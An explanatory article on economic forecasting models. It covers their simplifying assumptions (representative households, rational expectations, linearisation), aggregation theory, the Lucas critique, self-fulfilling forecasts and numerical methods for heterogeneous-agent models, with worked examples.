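# Simplifying assumptions in economic forecasting models, and how far the forecasts can be improved

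## What economic forecasting models predict and what they leave out

Economic forecasting estimates an economy's future path, especially output growth, inflation and unemployment. A forecasting model is a set of equations or a computer program that turns past figures and assumptions about the future into these estimates. A national economy has millions of households and firms, but most of the models that central banks and finance ministries use contain either a single imagined household or only totals such as national consumption. Economists simplify partly because data are scarce and detailed models are hard to solve, and partly because a simple formula often forecasts at least as well as an elaborate one. How much a simplification matters depends on what the model is for.

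### What forecasters predict, and for whom

Output usually means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for rising prices. Inflation is the rate at which consumer prices rise, and unemployment is the share of the workforce that wants a job and lacks one. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) collected forecasts of all three from 32 forecasters. The median forecasts were that output would grow at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in the quarter then under way and by 2.2 percent in 2027, that unemployment would average 4.3 percent in 2027, and that consumer prices would rise by 2.3 percent a year over the decade to 2035. An estimate for the current or just-ended quarter, made before the official figure is out, is called a nowcast. Even a nowcast can change quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the Philadelphia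 Fed panel put inflation for that quarter at 6.0 percent, up from the 2.7 percent it had expected three months earlier.

Policymakers are the main users of economic forecasts. A change in interest rates takes time to affect spending and prices, so a central bank has to act on where it expects inflation to go. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He describes a quarterly forecast of inflation, growth, unemployment and spare capacity over the next three years. The Bank also publishes this forecast to explain its decisions to the public and to financial markets. Other institutions forecast further ahead. Correa-Jimenez, Davies and Siddique (2024), in *Macroeconomic modelling*, list a five-year horizon for the Office for Budget Responsibility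 (OBR), the watchdog over the UK's public finances, and a central forecast running to 2039 at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London.

### Few observations, late and revised

Economic forecasting models are based on a short record. The US GDP series in GnS Economics' *Weekly Forecasts 22/2026* (2026) starts in 1947 and covers 317 quarters and only about a dozen recessions. Economists cannot add to this record by experiment, because no central bank can raise interest rates for half of a country's people and hold them steady for the other half.

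The figures also arrive late and then change. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second after 60 days and a third after 90. It revises them every autumn, and again about every five years, as tax records and business censuses come in. Between 2000 and 2024, the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points from the first estimate to the third, according to BEA (2026), although these early revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014. Including later revisions, the average change from the first estimate to the latest is 1.2 points (BEA, 2023). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 3.4 percent in the first estimate.

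So forecasters start from an imprecise estimate of the current state of the economy. In an older BEA comparison covering 1983–2009, first estimates of growth differed from the latest figures by 1.3 percentage points on average. Forecasts that professional economists had made early in the quarter differed by 1.6 points. The first estimates were made after the quarter had ended, yet their average error was less than a fifth smaller than that of the forecasts.

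Sometimes part of the data is missing. After a government shutdown left the US unemployment and price figures for October 2025 incomplete, the Philadelphia Fed filled the gap for its panel with interpolated values.

### The families of model

The simplest formula in regular use is the autoregression (AR), which forecasts a variable only from its own recent values. Suppose the fitted rule is that next quarter's growth equals 1.5 plus 0.3 times this quarter's. After a quarter of 4.3 percent growth, the forecast is 2.8 percent, and putting 2.8 back into the rule gives 2.3 percent for the quarter after that. The forecasts soon settle near 2.1 percent, the long-run average implied by the rule. An autoregression leaves out people, banks and policy. Economists use it as a benchmark because a bigger model that forecasts no better has gained no accuracy from its extra detail.

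A vector autoregression (VAR) extends the idea to several variables. In a VAR of growth, inflation and unemployment, each variable has its own equation, which contains the recent values of all three. Economists use theory only to choose the variables. Even this small model has 39 numbers to estimate if it uses four past quarters of each variable.

Semi-structural models combine economic theory with equations fitted to data, and they are usually large. Examples include the Federal Reserve's FRB/US and the European Central Bank's (ECB) ECB-BASE. In ECB-BASE, for example, theory supplies a target for household spending, and actual spending moves towards it gradually. Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and Priftis explain in *ECB macroeconometric models for forecasting and policy analysis* that the data determine the speed. The OBR's model is similar. It has 627 variables but only 34 behavioural equations,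 and the rest of the model consists of accounting identities, technical relationships and outside inputs.

Economists derive the equations of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models from a theory in which households and firms plan ahead, markets clear, and random shocks hit the economy. Most current versions let prices and wages adjust slowly. The models are hard to solve, which keeps them small. For example, COMPASS, which the Bank of England adopted in 2011, forecasts 15 variables. The usual version has one imagined "representative" household, whose choices stand for those of all households.

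Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models are DSGE models in which households differ in income and wealth, while the equations for firms and the central bank are unchanged. Correa-Jimenez and colleagues describe a simple version in which some households have almost no ready cash, some live on wages and save against bad times, and some are rich and live mostly on capital gains. An interest-rate cut then helps debtors and hurts savers, which cannot happen in a model with only one household. The rich households, which spend little of any extra income, most resemble the single household in the standard DSGE model.

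Agent-based models (ABMs) drop the requirement that everyone's plans fit together. A programmer gives many households, firms and banks rules of behaviour, lets them interact through networks, and adds up the results. Booms and slumps can arise in the simulation without any outside shock. The simplifying assumptions are in the rules, which the programmer has to choose.

Surveys collect forecasts without requiring any particular method. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed has run it since 1990. The euro area has its own, which the ECB (2026) last published on 30 October. Panel members use different methods. Of the 24 who answered a question on method in the third quarter of 2026, half used an estimate of the "natural" rate of unemployment, the rate at which the economy is in balance. *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs,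 2026) found that news about unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate mattered most for forecasters' short-term forecasts. A survey leaves out the reasoning behind the forecasts, so nobody can rerun the median forecast with a different interest rate.

Formulas and opinion are less separate in practice than in this list. Bernanke notes that no central bank relies on models alone. Staff and policymakers adjust a model's output when they know of something the equations omit, and their judgement sometimes affects the forecast more than the model does.

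### The main simplifications

The same few shortcuts recur across these families, in different combinations.

- Adding up unlike people, or aggregation, means working with national totals as though it made no difference who earns and who spends. Move £1,000 from someone who saves it to someone who spends it, and total income is unchanged while total spending rises.
- A representative household goes further and gives the totals a single mind, with one income and one plan. Theory justifies this only under narrow conditions.
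- Rational expectations is the assumption that people in a model forecast as well as the model itself does. If the equations imply that a tax cut today will bring a tax rise in five years, every household already knows and can save for it. The economists who run ECB-BASE can switch this off and have people forecast with a small VAR instead.
- Linearisation replaces curved relationships by straight lines, so that a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Ciccarelli and colleagues judge that roughly linear models were adequate for most purposes in the calm years before 2007. They are a poor guide near a floor: a central bank that has already cut its rate to about zero cannot do much more of the same.
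- Fixed parameters are numbers, like the 0.3 in the autoregression above, that stay the same throughout the forecast. A structural break, meaning a lasting change in how the economy works, makes numbers fitted to older data wrong.
- Missing sectors are parts of the economy with no equations of their own. The ECB's first DSGE model had no banks, and financial trouble could enter only as an unexplained shock to borrowing costs. The version that fully replaced it in 2020 has a banking sector.
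- Conditioning assumptions are paths fed in from outside the model. The Bank of England takes future interest rates from financial markets and adds set paths for government policy, exchange rates and commodity prices. Its policymakers may not believe those paths, in which case, as Bernanke points out, the central forecast does not fully reflect their own view of the economy.

### Forecasting an outcome and working out the effect of a policy

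A model can be good at predicting next year's inflation but useless to a policymaker who wants to know how much lower inflation would be if interest rates were a percentage point higher, or the reverse.

If a central bank raises rates whenever it sees inflation coming, rate rises will tend to precede high inflation in the data. A vector autoregression (VAR) can use this pattern to forecast inflation quite well, because a rate rise is a sign of inflation ahead. But someone who read the pattern as cause and effect would mistakenly conclude that cutting rates lowers inflation.

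Fixed parameters are the best-known example of a simplification that is safe for forecasting under existing policy but not for predicting the effects of a new one. Coefficients that reflect past policy can still be used to forecast as long as policy follows the same pattern. If the pattern changes, the coefficients may change too, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. The large models of that decade had failed to foresee high inflation and unemployment together, and the Cleveland Fed identifies their neglect of expectations as their greatest weakness. Forecasters often used those models to predict the effects of policy changes, where this neglect did the most harm.

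An assumption can distort a forecast without distorting an estimate of a policy's effect. To estimate the effect of a rate rise, an economist runs a model with the rise and without it, then subtracts one path from the other. If the assumed oil price is too low in both runs and the model is linear, the error cancels exactly, whereas in a forecast it remains in full. But the reverse can also happen. Using a single representative household may do little harm to a forecast of next quarter's total consumption, yet a model with only one household can't be used to compare giving a tax rebate to the rich with giving it to the poor.

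Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, concluded that economists should stop using one model for every purpose. Blanchard (2018) proposed five kinds of model, including separate ones for forecasting and policy. For forecasting alone, he put accuracy first and favoured statistical models (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*). For the effects of policy, he wanted more economic structure and a close fit to the data, but did not insist on deriving every equation from individual choices. The blog Mainly Macro (2016) endorsed this but doubted his claim that most economists agree, because academics learn in graduate school to distrust any policy model without such derivations.

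### How to measure accuracy

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match the past almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Economists therefore rely on out-of-sample tests, in which a model forecasts data not used to build or fit it. They then summarise the forecast errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

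Here is an invented example, with growth in percent and each error equal to the outcome minus the forecast.

| Quarter | Outcome | Model's forecast | Model's error | AR forecast | AR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

The model's MAE is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 points. Its RMSE is √[(1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4] = √3, or about 1.73. The benchmark autoregression's RMSE is √[(4 + 4 + 1 + 9) / 4], or about 2.12. The ratio of the two RMSEs is 1.73 / 2.12, or about 0.82, so the model's RMSE is 18 percent lower than the benchmark's. A ratio of 1 would mean the two were equally accurate by this measure, and a ratio above 1 would mean the model was less accurate.

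The slump in quarter 4, which both methods missed by the same amount, strongly affects that result. Without it the ratio would be 0.58. A single shock that nobody foresaw pulls every ratio towards 1, so comparisons can change a good deal with the years a researcher includes.

A fair test also uses only the information available at the time. In *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (2010) compared the US survey with autoregressions for 1985–2007. For each survey date, he refitted the autoregression to the latest 60 quarters of data as they stood before later revisions. The Philadelphia Fed still publishes comparisons with the same benchmarks.

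Stark also had to choose which version of GDP to count as the outcome. The survey's RMSE for current-quarter growth was 1.40 points against the first official release, but 1.87 points when the same forecasts were compared with figures published nine quarters later. The survey's RMSE relative to the benchmarks also changed, but revisions rarely changed which forecast was more accurate, because they altered the benchmark's errors along with the survey's.

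## Theory of aggregation and what it says about one-household models

A representative household can stand for millions of real ones only if total spending does not depend on who receives an extra pound. In 1953, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out exactly when this holds. His condition concerns Engel curves, which show how much a household spends on a good at each level of income, at fixed prices. Total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if all households' Engel curves are straight lines with the same slope (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015).

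Suppose household *i* has income *yᵢ* and spends *aᵢ + bᵢyᵢ*. Total spending is then the sum of the *aᵢ* plus the sum of the *bᵢyᵢ*. If every household has the same slope *b*, the second sum is *b* times total income, so total spending doesn't depend on how income is distributed. The fixed amounts *aᵢ* can differ, so households may have different basic needs, but they must all spend the same share of an extra pound.

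Two households break the condition if household A spends 90 percent of any extra income and household B spends 20 percent. An economist who replaces them with one average household will assume that it spends 55 percent.

| How a gain of 100 is split | A spends | B spends | Actual total | One-household forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to each | 45 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 to A, 40 to B | 54 | 8 | 62 | 55 |
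| All to A | 90 | 0 | 90 | 55 |
| All to B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 55 |

The forecast is exactly right in the first row, although neither household behaves like the average one. It would stay right as long as gains were split equally. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions a similar exception to Gorman's condition, in which tastes may differ if each household's share of total income never changes and each spends a constant fraction of its income on every good at given prices. He thought few economists would find either set of conditions plausible. Household data support him, because the Engel curves they produce tend to bend. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative's preferences to have the same structure as the population's. Their condition is just as severe, because it holds only if everyone's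 utility is linear in what they receive, so that the thousandth pound is worth as much as the first.

A forecaster does not need exact aggregation. If each group's share of income barely changes from one quarter to the next, a spending rate fitted to national totals will predict spending well in most quarters, but poorly when a tax rebate or a slump falls mainly on one group.

### How little individual rationality implies about totals

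In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that, without Gorman's condition, assuming that each household is rational implies almost nothing about how the totals must behave. They studied excess demand, the quantity of each good that people want at given prices minus the quantity they already own. Only three properties of a rational person's excess demand are sure to carry over to the total. It has no sudden jumps as prices change, it stays the same if every price doubles, and the value of what people want to acquire equals the value of what they want to give up.

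Debreu also proved the converse, that some population of textbook consumers will generate any pattern of total excess demand with these three properties, at least when no price is close to zero. The total can therefore break rules that each person obeys. For example, a group of rational people can choose one basket of goods when a second is affordable, then later choose the second when the first is affordable, which no rational person would do individually.

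This makes the effect of a tax hard to calculate. The market may have several equilibria, or sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and theory does not determine which one the economy will reach after the tax changes. Prices may also fail to return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. A model with a single textbook household has one stable equilibrium, and Kirman thinks macroeconomists adopted it for this reason. On his account, they assumed that the totals were well behaved because they could not derive it.

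Making the households more alike does not solve the problem. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that households with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can produce the same range of patterns. The difficulty disappears only when the incomes are exactly equal, which in effect reduces the model to one household.

These theorems, however, concern what could happen in some conceivable economy, not what is likely in a real one. Differences between people can even make totals more regular. If each shopper switches brands abruptly but at a different price, total sales change smoothly. Werner Hildenbrand found in 1983 that if each higher income class has fewer people than the one below, total demand for a good always falls as its price rises, even when some individuals' demand does not. Actual incomes don't quite follow that pattern, as Kirman points out, but Jean-Michel Grandmont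 later obtained a similar result from widely spread preferences. Whether totals behave regularly therefore has to be checked in data. This is no problem for an autoregression, which assumes nothing about individuals, but it is more of a problem for a one-household DSGE model, because its equations restrict the totals by treating the country as a single person.

### A representative that prefers what everyone rejects

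If economists do find an imaginary household whose choices always match the totals, they often use its preferences to judge policy. They count a reform as an improvement if it makes this representative household better off.

Kirman's best-known objection is that the representative household may prefer one situation when every real household prefers another. He cites a 1984 numerical example by Michael Jerison in which two people receive fixed shares of total income, and both prices and total income differ between two situations. Both people prefer what they buy in the second situation, but the representative, whose purchases equal their combined purchases in each situation, prefers the first. This can happen because the economist infers the representative's preferences from combined purchases alone, which do not show how well each person's purchases suit that person.

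Such a reversal doesn't harm a forecast, since the representative still buys the right amounts. Kirman also objects that a policy often affects only some people, so a representative that matched the totals before the change may not match them afterwards. This objection matters more for prediction. He cites a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe in which margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares, constrain only some investors. Economists can build one representative investor for the market before the requirements and another for the market after them, but the two differ, and the first gives misleading predictions of the requirements' effect.

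### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique would apply even if all households were identical. As Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), fitted equations describe people's best responses to the circumstances they expect, including policy.

One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had used a fitted investment equation to estimate the effects of tax policies, including this credit, and treated each change as permanent. But governments meant the credit to be temporary, so that firms would bring forward purchases in a slump.

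A simple example that ignores the tax on profits shows how much this matters. A machine costs 100 and the credit is 10. Lucas assumed that each year capital costs 14 percent and machines lose 15 percent of their value. The cost of using the machine for one year is its price after the credit, plus 14 percent, minus the value of the 85 percent that remains. For the temporary policy, he assumed a credit that lasts a year on average and then stays off for five.

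| Policy | Price after credit | Price plus 14% | Expected value of what remains | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | 100 | 114.0 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| Permanent credit | 90 | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Temporary credit, now off | 100 | 114.0 | 83.3 | 30.7 |
| Temporary credit, now on | 90 | 102.6 | 85.0 | 17.6 |

A permanent credit lowers the yearly cost by only 2.9, because it also lowers the machine's resale value, since next year's buyers can get a new one for 90 as well. When a temporary credit takes effect, the cost falls by 13.1, so the effect on the amount of capital firms want is about 4.5 times as large. An economist who applied the estimate for a permanent credit to a temporary one would underestimate the effect by that factor. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust, but still thought the true stimulus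 could be several times the estimate.

The same argument applied to the Phillips curve, a fitted relationship between inflation and unemployment. Models of the time implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. Once high inflation becomes the policy, firms expect it, and the extra output disappears.

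Lucas's critique gave economists a reason to build models from individual decisions, because tastes and technology seemed less likely than spending habits to depend on policy. If economists could estimate tastes and technology, they could calculate what people would do under a policy that nobody had tried. This is the main argument for DSGE models, and it is also why Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, still wants any replacement for rational expectations to have some immunity to the critique.

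Lucas called his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. Forecasters already refitted their equations often, and if an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they shifted it down. These adjustments kept up with slow changes in behaviour while policy followed its usual pattern. His exception was a policy change that people understand at once. If a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, households will not cut their spending by much, because they know that their income will recover. Spending as a share of after-tax income jumps immediately, so even next quarter's forecast is wrong.

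### Published forecasts that change the outcome

People can react to a forecast as well as to a policy. A central bank's inflation forecast may affect wage demands and market interest rates, and through them inflation. If the bank corrects its forecast for this reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Some social scientists concluded that a published forecast could be right only by luck.

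Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. If *R(P)* is the outcome when the forecaster publishes *P*, the forecast is correct when *R(P) = P*. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains the proof with a graph. If outcomes stay between a lowest and a highest value, and small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the curve of outcomes must cross the line where outcome equals forecast. The forecast at that crossing is correct.

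In an invented example, farmers plant more wheat when the published price forecast is high, which pushes the price down, so a forecast of *P* produces a price of 150 − 0.5*P*. A forecast of 120 produces a price of 90, and a revised forecast of 90 produces 105, but a forecast of 100 produces exactly 100. If farmers react more strongly, so that the price is 250 − 1.5*P*, the revisions go from 120 to 70 to 145 and get steadily worse, yet 100 is still correct. A correct forecast can therefore exist even if repeated correction would never find it. Grunberg and Modigliani made the general point in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. They argued that the endless regress of corrections had led people to think correct public prediction might be impossible, and that Buck had misunderstood how their theorem dealt with it.

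The condition about small changes is essential. Suppose unemployment will be 7 percent unless the government acts, action will lower it to 5 percent, and the government acts whenever the published forecast is above 6 percent. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 6 percent leads to unemployment of 5 percent, and any other forecast leads to unemployment of 7 percent.

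Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it is hard. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know every equation in the economy, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, added uncertainty to a model of a whole economy and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes more progress on computing such forecasts, but also warns that a forecaster can satisfy a demanding test of statistical consistency with the outcomes and still do as badly as possible on the loss the forecasts were supposed to reduce.

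Economists therefore cannot rule out accurate public forecasts on principle. A good forecasting record also does not prove that a model is good, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Palacio-Vera gives the example of bank runs, in which people do what they expect others to do. If everyone believes a forecast of a run, there will be one, even if the bank was sound.

### Can a false assumption be good enough?

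The classic defence of using a model with an assumption known to be false, such as a single household, is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Mäki's *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* describes the essay as a mix of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can assemble several different positions. But Friedman's argument about prediction is largely right for forecasting. If a one-household model predicted next year's growth better than its rivals in a fair test, a forecaster would have little reason to care whether Gorman's condition held.

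A separate defence is that people can understand and check a small model. Arnold Kling, a longtime critic of representative households, grants in his writing for Econlib that readers of a standard model can solve the equations themselves and get a sense of what drives the result. Outsiders cannot easily do this with a large simulation. The small model therefore has an advantage when a committee has to decide whether to trust a forecast.

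Economists can check the algebra of a one-household model, but when the model fails, Kirman notes, they can't tell whether the theory of behaviour is wrong or only the assumption that there is one household. For example, US consumption was smoother than the theory of a single forward-looking consumer seemed to allow, and economists wrote a large technical literature trying to explain why. Richard Clarida then got similarly smooth consumption from a model where everyone follows the theory and people differ only in age.

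Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) tested both Friedman's defence and the remedy economists adopted after Lucas in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*. They simulated an economy in which households differ in wealth and productivity, can borrow only up to a limit, and work either full time or not at all. They set its parameters to match the spread of wealth and earnings in the United States. Then they fitted a standard one-household model to the simulated totals, as if these were real data, and repeated this under different tax policies.

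The one-household model beat a vector autoregression by a wide margin on a statistical measure of fit, which most DSGE models would not do on actual US data. An economist who saw only the totals would have had no reason to suspect the model. But it attributed more than half of the ups and downs in hours worked to random changes in people's tastes. The simulated economy had no such changes, and they appeared in the model because it treated many households as one.

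The numbers the model treats as fixed also changed with tax policy. One was how strongly work responds to wages, which is crucial for predicting the effects of a tax change. In the simulation, this response depends on how many people are close to the point where a job becomes worth taking, and taxes change that number. When Chang and colleagues used the model fitted under one tax policy to predict the effects of another, its errors were much larger than its own margins of uncertainty. Building the model from a household's decisions had not protected it from the Lucas critique, because the household was a summary of a population that reacts to policy.

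This counts against using Friedman's argument to defend policy analysis with such a model. Success at predicting the totals under one tax system was no evidence of success under another, and real economies change their tax systems too rarely to provide many tests. The objection is much weaker for forecasts made while policy stays the same.

How serious the problem is also depends on how households differ. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) ran a related simulation with the same two features, limited insurance against bad luck and all-or-nothing work. They found that a single household could reproduce the totals only if its preferences were unstable or had an implausible shape. With only one of the features present, An, Chang and Kim (2009) found that a representative household did well. Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi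 tried a similar experiment with firms and monetary policy. Some of the numbers that the simplified model treats as fixed shifted too, but the interest-rate policy it recommended still worked well in the more detailed economy.

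## Theory of expectations and the cost of solving detailed models

Economists can avoid the errors of a one-household model by modeling many different households, but the model then becomes much harder to solve. Most of the difficulty comes from rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast as well as the model itself. To do so, they have to track everything that moves prices, which in a model with many households includes everyone else's wealth.

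### Muth's market

John Muth proposed rational expectations in 1961. His main example was a single market in which producers decide how much to make before they know the price. In Moll's version, prices and quantities are deviations from their long-run averages, so a price of −1 means one unit below average. Buyers demand −β*p*, where *p* is the price and β measures how strongly they respond to it. Producers supply γ*pᵉ* + *u*, where *pᵉ* is the price they expected when they began production, γ measures how strongly they respond to that expectation, and *u* is a random shock such as good weather.

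The price settles where demand equals supply:

−β*p* = γ*pᵉ* + *u*, so *p* = −(γ/β)*pᵉ* − *u*/β.

A higher expected price lowers the actual price, because producers bring more to market. Muth assumed that producers understand this and expect the price that the equation gives on average. If E[*u*] is the shock they expect, then

*pᵉ* = −(γ/β)*pᵉ* − E[*u*]/β, so *pᵉ* = −E[*u*]/(β + γ).

Suppose β and γ are both 1 and producers expect a shock of 2, perhaps because last year's shock was 4 and half of a shock usually carries over. The formula gives an expected price of −2/(1 + 1) = −1. If the shock is 2, producers supply −1 + 2 = 1 and buyers want 1 at a price of −1, so the expectation comes true. If the shock is 3, the price falls to −2. Producers' errors come only from the part of the shock that nobody could have predicted.

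Before Muth, economists usually assumed that people extrapolate from past prices. If the shock is 2 every year and producers always expect last year's price, a price that starts at 0 alternates between −2 and 0 for ever, so the producers are wrong every year. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott objected in 1971 that such errors would be persistent, costly and easy to correct.

Rational expectations was also practical because economists could derive what people expected from the model's equations instead of measuring it. Lucas wanted a computer program that would take a policy rule and predict how the economy would behave under it. In small models, rational expectations made such a program possible.

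### The Krusell–Smith economy

In a standard model with one household, anyone forecasting wages and interest rates needs to know only the economy's stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and its productivity. In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published the best-known version with many households. The households in it start out alike but have different luck in the labour market and cannot insure against it, so some build up wealth while others run theirs down. They all face the same interest rate and the same wage for a given amount of work.

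A household deciding how much to save needs to forecast future wages and interest rates. These depend on how much capital firms will have, which is the sum of what all households save. Total saving depends on who holds the wealth, because households with almost no wealth save a different share of an extra pound than rich households do. To forecast rationally, each household therefore has to know the whole distribution of wealth and income, and how everyone else saves, so that it can work out the distribution in each later year.

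The households need the distribution only to forecast prices, and they could ignore it if Gorman's condition held for saving.

Economists write the household's problem as an equation for the value of being in a given position:

*V*(*s*, *g*, *z*) = max [*U*(*c*) + δ E *V*(*s′*, *g′*, *z′*)].

Here *s* is the household's own wealth and income, *g* is their distribution across all households, and *z* is productivity. The household chooses its consumption *c* to maximise its satisfaction today, *U*(*c*), plus the expected value of its position next year. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because people care a little less about the future, and a prime marks next year's value. Mathematicians call an equation like this, with an entire distribution inside *V*, the master equation, and some call it the "Monster equation".

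The simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer is to allow each variable a few possible values and find the best choice for every combination. With ten values per variable, three variables give 10³ = 1,000 cases and twenty give 10²⁰. A computer that worked through a billion cases a second would need a millionth of a second for three variables and about 3,200 years for twenty. Economists call this the curse of dimensionality. Moll's example of a distribution is a histogram with 100,000 bars, each a variable. Ten values for each bar would give 10 to the power of 100,000 cases.

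Simulating the distribution is easy, because once a computer has every household's saving rule, it can move the population forward a year with one matrix multiplication. The problem becomes hard when households inside the model must forecast the distribution, because they then need a plan for every distribution that might arise.

Under rational expectations, households can't use the simpler method of forecasting next year's interest rate from this year's alone. Two different distributions can produce the same rate today but different rates next year, so a household that looked only at the current rate would be ignoring information.

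### Tracking only average capital

Krusell and Smith found a shortcut. They let households track average capital and ignore the rest of the distribution. They began with a guess at the rule that links next quarter's average capital to this quarter's, and solved the households' saving problem as if the guess were true. Then they simulated the economy, fitted a new rule to the simulated data and started again, until the rule stopped changing. For good times they arrived at

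log *K′* = 0.095 + 0.962 log *K*,

where *K* is average capital this quarter and *K′* is average capital next quarter. The rule's R², the share of the variation in next quarter's capital that it accounts for, was 0.999998. Households that knew only the average would make almost no mistakes.

The fit is so close because most households in the model save nearly the same share of an extra pound. The poorest do not, but they own so little capital that their behaviour hardly affects the total. Gorman's condition therefore does not hold exactly, but it nearly holds for the households that own most of the capital.

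R² slightly overstates the rule's accuracy because it measures forecasts one quarter ahead, each made from the correct starting point. Over several quarters, small errors in the same direction add up. With a coefficient of 0.962, a constant error of 0.01 percent a quarter eventually grows to 0.01/(1 − 0.962), or about 0.26 percent, which is still small.

A more serious limitation is that the shortcut does not suit every economy. In Krusell and Smith's basic model, a simple formula gives the interest rate once total capital is known. In Mark Huggett's 1993 model, households lend to one another, and the computer must search for the interest rate at which lending and borrowing balance. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that the organisers of a project comparing solution methods, published in 2010, first asked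 every team to solve both models, with shocks to the whole economy added to Huggett's. No team could solve Huggett's model, and the organisers dropped it.

### Linear approximations

Most recent HANK models avoid the master equation through linearisation. Economists first find the steady state, where the totals would stay constant if no shocks hit the economy, and then approximate small movements around it with linear equations. In 2009 Michael Reiter showed how to do this for the totals without linearising how each household's decisions depend on its own finances, so a household at its borrowing limit still behaves differently from one with savings.

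In a linear model, people respond only to the average path they expect for prices, not to the uncertainty around it. Households can therefore act as though they knew all future wages and interest rates. They do not need to forecast a distribution, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Reiter's system of equations still grows with the number of different positions a household can be in. Auclert, Bardóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Using the Sequence-Space Jacobian to Solve and Estimate Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, avoided this by working with paths through time. A sequence-space Jacobian is a table of responses. In the table linking interest rates to consumption, the entry in row *t* and column *s* is the change in total consumption in quarter *t* when people learn today that the interest rate in quarter *s* will be slightly higher.

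Suppose a one-point rise in this quarter's interest rate cuts this quarter's consumption by 0.3 percent, and an expected one-point rise next quarter cuts it by 0.2 percent. If both rates rise by a point, this quarter's consumption falls by 0.5 percent. The economist needs no other information about the households to calculate this. A table of these effects covering 300 quarters has 300 rows and 300 columns, whether households can be in 3,500 positions or 250,000.

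The direct way to fill in the table is to change one future interest rate at a time, work backwards to find how households would react, and then follow the distribution forwards, which takes 300 rounds. Auclert and colleagues need only one backward round, because in a linear model a household's reaction to a change ten quarters away is the same whatever today's date is. This reduces the computation by a factor of about 300. They then combine the households' tables with the equations for firms and solve for the path of capital at which all markets clear. Their answers to specific shocks differed from those of Reiter's method by less than a billionth of a percent.

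The speed matters most for estimation, in which an economist tests many parameter values to find the ones that best fit real data. Auclert and colleagues found the best-fitting values on a laptop in under nine minutes for a HANK model with two kinds of savings, one easy to spend and the other costly to withdraw. Measuring the uncertainty around those values took 200,000 trials and just under twelve hours.

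Households in these models still have rational expectations, and the economy as a whole still responds in proportion to the shock. The method also cannot explain why risky assets pay more than safe ones or how households divide their savings between them, because both depend on uncertainty that linearisation removes. It can handle large shocks whose effects are not proportional to their size, but only if people in the model know the economy's whole future path once the shock has hit.

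Moll gives a simple example of what linear methods can miss. In it, *x* measures the state of the economy and changes at the rate *x* − *x*³, plus random shocks. The economy can settle at 1, which represents normal times, or at −1, a lasting slump. A linear approximation around normal times replaces *x* − *x*³ with −2(*x* − 1). If a shock pushes the economy to −0.5, the true rate of change is −0.375, so the economy sinks towards the slump, but the approximation gives +3, a rapid recovery.

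Olivier Blanchard wrote in 2014 that economists had assumed linearity for technical reasons and then come to believe the world worked that way. After the inflation of 2021–22, economists at the ECB concluded that linear models had understated the effect of large energy-price shocks.

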